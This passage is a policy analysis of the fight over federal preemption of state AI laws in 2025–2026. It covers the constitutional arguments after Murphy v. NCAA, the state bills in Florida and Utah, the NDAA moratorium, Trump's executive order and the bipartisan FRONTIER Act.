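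The Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, which clearly includes AI services sold nationwide. If Congress wrote national rules for chatbots and expressly displaced the states' rules, the Supremacy Clause would leave Utah little basis for a challenge in court, however useful its policy experiments were. Cox's prediction is much more likely to hold where Congress has passed nothing, because the president's wishes alone do not displace state law.

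The Tenth Amendment limits how Congress can preempt state laws. It reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government, and the Supreme Court reads it to forbid "commandeering", which means ordering states to pass, keep or enforce laws. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court struck down a federal statute that barred states from authorizing sports betting. Congress could have banned sports betting itself, but it had instead told state legislatures which laws they could pass. The Court held that a federal law validly preempts state law only if it imposes restrictions or confers rights on private actors.

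The House's summer text said that no state "may enforce" its AI laws, which sounds like an order to the states. Riggs, a law student, explains in *Moratoria After Murphy*, an essay for a Yale regulation blog, why the wording probably does not matter. The Airline Deregulation Act also tells states what they may not enforce, and in *Murphy* the Supreme Court read it as giving airlines a right against state regulation.

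A moratorium with no federal rules is a harder case because airlines freed from state price rules still faced federal constraints, whereas an AI company might face none specific to AI. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, doubts that the summer provision would have survived in court. He argues that courts have often looked for either a comprehensive federal scheme or a clear sign that uniformity justifies displacing state law, and that they hesitate when Congress leaves "an empty field". He also thinks that barring states from traditional roles such as consumer protection, without offering an alternative, could amount to commandeering. The Supreme Court gave this view some support in *Murphy*, where it wrote that preemption rests on a federal law that "regulates the conduct of private actors".

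Riggs answers that Congress can create a federal right without a regulatory scheme. The Civil Rights Act of 1866 gave citizens of every race the same right to make contracts, but it didn't set up a system for making them. A moratorium would likewise give a chatbot company a right not to face certain state laws. He adds that under the Commerce Clause, courts already strike down state laws that burden interstate commerce too heavily, even when Congress has not acted. The Supreme Court did this when it threw out Illinois's special mudflap rule for trucks. He thinks it would be odd if Congress could not do the same by statute.

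Riggs says the opposing view comes from confusing express preemption with field preemption, in which courts infer from how thorough federal rules are that Congress meant to displace state law. Courts don't need to infer this when Congress has said so expressly. This is a good reply to Hung, who treats the summer provision as closer to field preemption even though its text expressly preempted state law. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 also seems to support Riggs. Hung says the act survived because it reflected a coherent federal policy, but Congress did not replace the state taxes it blocked with federal ones.

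A clearly drafted moratorium would probably have survived a challenge under *Murphy*, though the Supreme Court has not ruled on one like it. If the November provision had included federal standards, as some drafts reportedly did, the governors would have had almost no constitutional objection left. Their policy argument is much stronger, and Riggs himself thinks broad preemption without a federal standard would be a bad idea.

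### Florida's AI Bill of Rights

DeSantis announced his own AI legislation, an "AI Bill of Rights," on December 4. It would have given parents more control over children's use of chatbots, restricted deepfakes and the use of people's likenesses, banned AI therapy, and kept Chinese AI tools out of state government, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis rolls out AI regulation proposal*. He also wanted to stop utilities from charging customers for data centers.

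News From The States reported that the Florida Senate passed the main bill, SB 482, with only two Republicans voting against it. The House never took it up, and it died when the regular session ended on March 13, 2026 (LegiScan's *FL S0482* (2026)). DeSantis then added AI to a special session on redistricting. On April 28 the Senate passed a new version 37 to 1, but the House refused again.

House Speaker Daniel Perez, also a Republican, objected on the procedural ground that nobody had filed a House bill before the session began, as Mitchell reported in *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill* (2026). His more relevant reason here was that Trump had called for federal AI policy and Congress would act "soon", though he said DeSantis was right to want to protect children, according to WGCU News' *House again rejects DeSantis’ artificial intelligence, vaccine measures* (2026). The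 House did agree to a separate measure requiring companies that build huge data centers to pay for their own electricity and water.

Trump was not the only reason DeSantis' AI bill failed in the Florida House. Axios' *Florida House snubs DeSantis again, punting AI and vaccine bills* (2026) describes a governor near the end of his term whose influence had collapsed, and the House rejected his vaccine bill on the same day. Still, Florida ended up without the chatbot rules that DeSantis had accused Congress of trying to block, even though no federal law prevented them.

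### Utah's HB 286

The White House intervened directly in Utah. Fiefia's HB 286 would have required large AI developers to assess catastrophic risks and harms to children, publish safety and child-protection plans, and report safety incidents to the state. It would also have protected whistleblowers and set civil penalties. On February 12, 2026, the administration sent the state senate's majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda" but gave no legal reasons. A source told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that officials had already spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill and had offered no changes that would make it acceptable.

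The bill had cleared committee in January. The House majority leader then moved to set it aside, and it never received a final vote, UPR reported. The House speaker said he understood the administration's concerns and that legislators would keep studying the bill. Utah legislators ended their session on March 6 without passing any of the AI bills they had debated, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026). Fiefia expected to try again the next year. By then the White House had lobbied against AI bills in at least six Republican-led states, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in National Review's *Trump Is Correct*.

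HB 286 also doesn't fit neatly into Cox's distinction between developing AI and using it. A plan to keep a chatbot from harming children concerns use, but a review of catastrophic risks concerns the model itself, which Cox had said government should leave alone. He still defended the state's authority to decide.

On November 22, 2026, a bipartisan council of the National Governors Association, with Cox among its four leaders, proposed a different division of authority: the federal government would handle national risks as companies develop AI, while states would protect their residents and govern its use. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘Humans must stay in control’*, reports that the plan also calls for independent safety reviews of advanced models. Under this plan, Utah would probably handle Fiefia's child-protection plans, and the federal government would handle his catastrophic-risk reviews.

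## Did state opposition keep preemption out of the bill?

State opposition probably helped keep preemption out of the NDAA, but there is little evidence that it was decisive. Congress never voted on the November provision, so there is no roll call to show whether governors or attorneys general changed any member's position. The provision also already faced resistance from the defense committees and some Senate Democrats when the first of the states' November letters arrived.

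### How the provision fell out

Scalise said on December 2 that the NDAA "wasn't the best place" for preemption. He explained to reporters that preemption was a measure "you have to build a separate coalition on", according to PYMNTS's *State AI Moratorium Dropped From Defense Authorization Bill* (2025). Thune also sounded doubtful that day. The Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House* quotes him calling the moratorium "controversial" and saying that both sides were "kind of dug in".

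The compromise bill that the House Armed Services Committee released on December 7 left preemption out, MeriTalk reported. The House passed it that week, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025), and the Senate sent it to Trump before Christmas.

Scalise's remark about a separate coalition explains much of why preemption was left out. The NDAA already had a coalition. In October, 77 senators had voted for the Senate's version, presumably including most of those who wanted preemption. Adding the measure would therefore have gained the bill few votes and put others at risk.

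Some Democrats threatened to oppose the defense bill if it preempted state AI laws. Markey and Warren (2025) asked Senate Democrats to oppose any NDAA that contained the moratorium, and told them they had "direct control" over whether it became law. Blocking the bill would have taken 41 senators, so without Republican votes, Democrats had that control only if nearly all 47 members of their caucus were willing to vote against a defense bill. In the House, the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) voted by a supermajority to oppose any preemption language in the NDAA. Republican leaders never tested these threats, so nobody knows whether they would have held.

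Lawmakers on both chambers' defense committees also resisted the preemption clause, according to the Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal. Their resistance mattered more than other members' because they were negotiating the text and could keep the clause out without a vote.

Other Republicans disliked preemption itself. Josh Hawley of Missouri, a frequent critic of technology companies, called it "a terrible provision" that should stay out of the bill. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia argued, much as the governors had, that states must keep the right to make their own AI laws.

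Negotiators also dropped the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting to China and some other countries. State officials had not campaigned against it, and it was in the Senate's version of the bill, but the White House reportedly opposed it. Preemption was in neither chamber's version and had more opponents, so it could well have failed without any letters from the states.

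### What the state officials added

The timing also counts against giving the November letters most of the credit. On November 20, Axios called the effort a long shot, citing the defense committees' leaders. Bonta's letter was dated November 21, and the attorneys general's joint letter came on November 25.

But state officials had been fighting preemption since May, and the members of Congress who opposed it in November pointed to that earlier opposition. Markey and Warren cited the "massive, bipartisan coalition" of governors, attorneys general and state lawmakers from earlier in the year. The November 26 letter from Rep. Matsui's office cited 40 attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers, the numbers from the summer letters. The attorneys general had sent their new letter only the day before.

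State officials probably mattered most to Republicans in Congress. A Republican senator would have found it awkward to oppose Trump's request alongside only Markey and Warren, and easier to say that he or she agreed with Governors DeSantis and Sanders and a few dozen Republican state legislators. The Washington Examiner reported that the resistance in Congress centered on states' rights and a feeling that Congress should write a national framework before it stopped states from acting, which were also the state officials' two main arguments. Thune, too, said the White House was looking for a text that preserved states' rights. This suggests that a successful text would have had to address the states' objections, but it doesn't prove that senators got their views from the states, since many Republicans already supported federalism.

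Advocacy groups made stronger claims about the opposition's effect. MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* quoted ARI's president, Brad Carson, as saying that the industry had "activated a movement that clapped back" and that Congress had "gotten the message". He credited parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers as well as state lawmakers. ARI had organized part of this coalition and had an obvious interest in its success, and Carson did not identify in the statement any member of Congress who had changed position.

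Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, a commentary from an AI news outlet, put more of the blame on preemption's supporters. It argued that Scalise and Cruz had united child-safety groups, followers of Steve Bannon and the left against them by twice asking for preemption without a meaningful federal standard. That is plausible, although some of the unpublished drafts reportedly contained federal standards. The commentary also noted that Nathan Leamer, who runs a group funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, had by the end endorsed a broader federal framework than the industry would have accepted six months earlier.

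The provision would probably have failed in December 2025 even if the governors and attorneys general had said nothing. Their opposition may, however, have made it fail sooner and led House leaders to give up without a vote.

### The executive order

Trump had a second plan, a draft executive order that leaked in November. It would have created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It would also have denied states with "onerous" AI laws their leftover money from BEAD, the broadband program that Cruz had tried to use in the summer. Broadband Breakfast reported that states would have about $21 billion left over after paying for their broadband projects. House leaders reportedly asked the White House to hold the order back while they tried to get preemption into the NDAA.

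Once the NDAA text appeared without it, Trump announced that he would go ahead. He signed the order on December 11. Its text, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains several instructions to federal agencies:

- The attorney general must set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy.
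- The Commerce Department must publish a list of onerous state laws within 90 days, and make the states that have them ineligible for leftover BEAD money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".
- Other agencies must consider whether they can reserve discretionary grants for states that have no conflicting AI law or that agree not to enforce it while they receive the money.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, must explain when that ban preempts state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".
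- White House advisers must draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The order's exception for child safety applies only to the draft bill, which must not propose preempting state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or the states' own use of AI. The exception does not restrict the task force or the funding conditions. If Utah required age checks for companion chatbots, the Justice Department could still sue over that law, and Commerce could still put it on the list. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the White House said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. But that promise is not in the order, and the White House later lobbied against a Utah bill that included child-protection plans.

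An executive order cannot displace state law by itself, because the Supremacy Clause does not cover a president's instructions to agencies. Suppose the administration objects to California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of advanced AI models. A preemption statute could have made SB 53 unenforceable on the day the statute took effect. Under the order, the task force has to sue California and persuade a judge that SB 53 violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. It might argue, for example, that the law burdens interstate commerce too heavily, as Illinois's mudflap rule did. California can keep enforcing the law until a court agrees. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* predicted that an order would have "far less teeth than legislation".

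The funding conditions are similarly weak because Congress decides what federal money is for, and an agency that adds its own condition must find authority for it in a statute. Cruz's summer proposal would have supplied that authority. Without it, a state that loses money can sue. The order's phrase "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law" does not specify how much the law allows.

### Lawsuits and money since December

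State officials responded to Trump's AI executive order much as they had to the NDAA proposal. Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator who wrote SB 53, promised to see the administration "in court" if it tried to enforce the order, according to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order*. DeSantis and Cox continued with their own AI plans. Before Trump signed the order, the National Conference of State Legislatures' president, an Illinois state representative, and president-elect, a Montana state senator, had already opposed overriding state AI laws "whether through executive action or legislation", S&P Global (2025) reported.

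The order does not seem to have discouraged legislators in general. The Associated Press reported in June 2026 that they had introduced more AI bills than the year before, including some from Republicans. The Illinois legislature almost unanimously passed a bill requiring developers of the most advanced models to hire independent auditors.

Reports conflict on whether the administration has sued a state over an AI law. In the same June story, the Associated Press found no indication that the White House had done so or withheld money. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) refers to suits by both the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. The second account is probably right because it is more specific and fits the order, which criticizes Colorado's law by name.

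No court ruled on the Colorado suits before the state changed the law. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group that opposes preemption, complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The change may be the order's biggest success so far, if federal pressure caused it. But Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, had said in 2025 that the old law burdened businesses, so the state had its own reasons to rewrite it.

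Trump had asked the FTC to issue its policy statement within 90 days, but it missed that deadline. On July 1 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed statement. Under the proposal, federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC answered that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". Courts do sometimes find implied preemption, but a court would first have to find a conflict between the laws, which a policy statement can't create.

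### A federal bill with narrower preemption

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, it offered federal rules, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists as public disclosures about the most advanced models, reports of safety incidents, whistleblower protections, and independent organizations to check developers' work.

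The draft was much closer to what the attorneys general had asked for than a bare moratorium, but state officials still objected, and 203 state legislators signed a letter against it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of advanced AI, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written.

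Obernolte and Trahan returned on July 23 with a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) explains that states could not impose new requirements on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. That would displace laws such as SB 53 and the Illinois auditing bill. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses and people who use AI, and their protections for minors. Most of the laws that the attorneys general had defended in November 2025, such as those on deepfakes and spam calls, would therefore survive. State attorneys general who opted in could also enforce the federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Weiser had made such enforcement power a condition of accepting preemption.

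The evidence that state legislators caused the change is no stronger than it was for the NDAA. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Scott Peters, a California Democrat who backed both versions, thanked "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" for improving the bill but did not mention state officials.

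In September, attorneys general wrote to Congress again, asking it to regulate AI. Reports differ on how many signed. Their November 2025 letter had also called for federal action.

Trahan moved further toward the states' position on November 19, after the midterm elections, with a new summary that calls for "floor preemption". This would leave stricter state laws in place, as Bonta had asked a year earlier. Democrats will control the House from January, which improves the idea's chances there, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the president could still veto AI legislation. A floor would also leave companies facing stricter rules in some states, the patchwork that Trump wants to end.

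### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

The next NDAA gives supporters of preemption another chance. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The bill still attracts AI measures that have little to do with military programs. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported one such attempt in September.

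As of early December, preemption does not appear to be part of the talks. This is weak evidence that it will stay out, because in 2025 Scalise announced his plan more than a month after both chambers had passed their bills.
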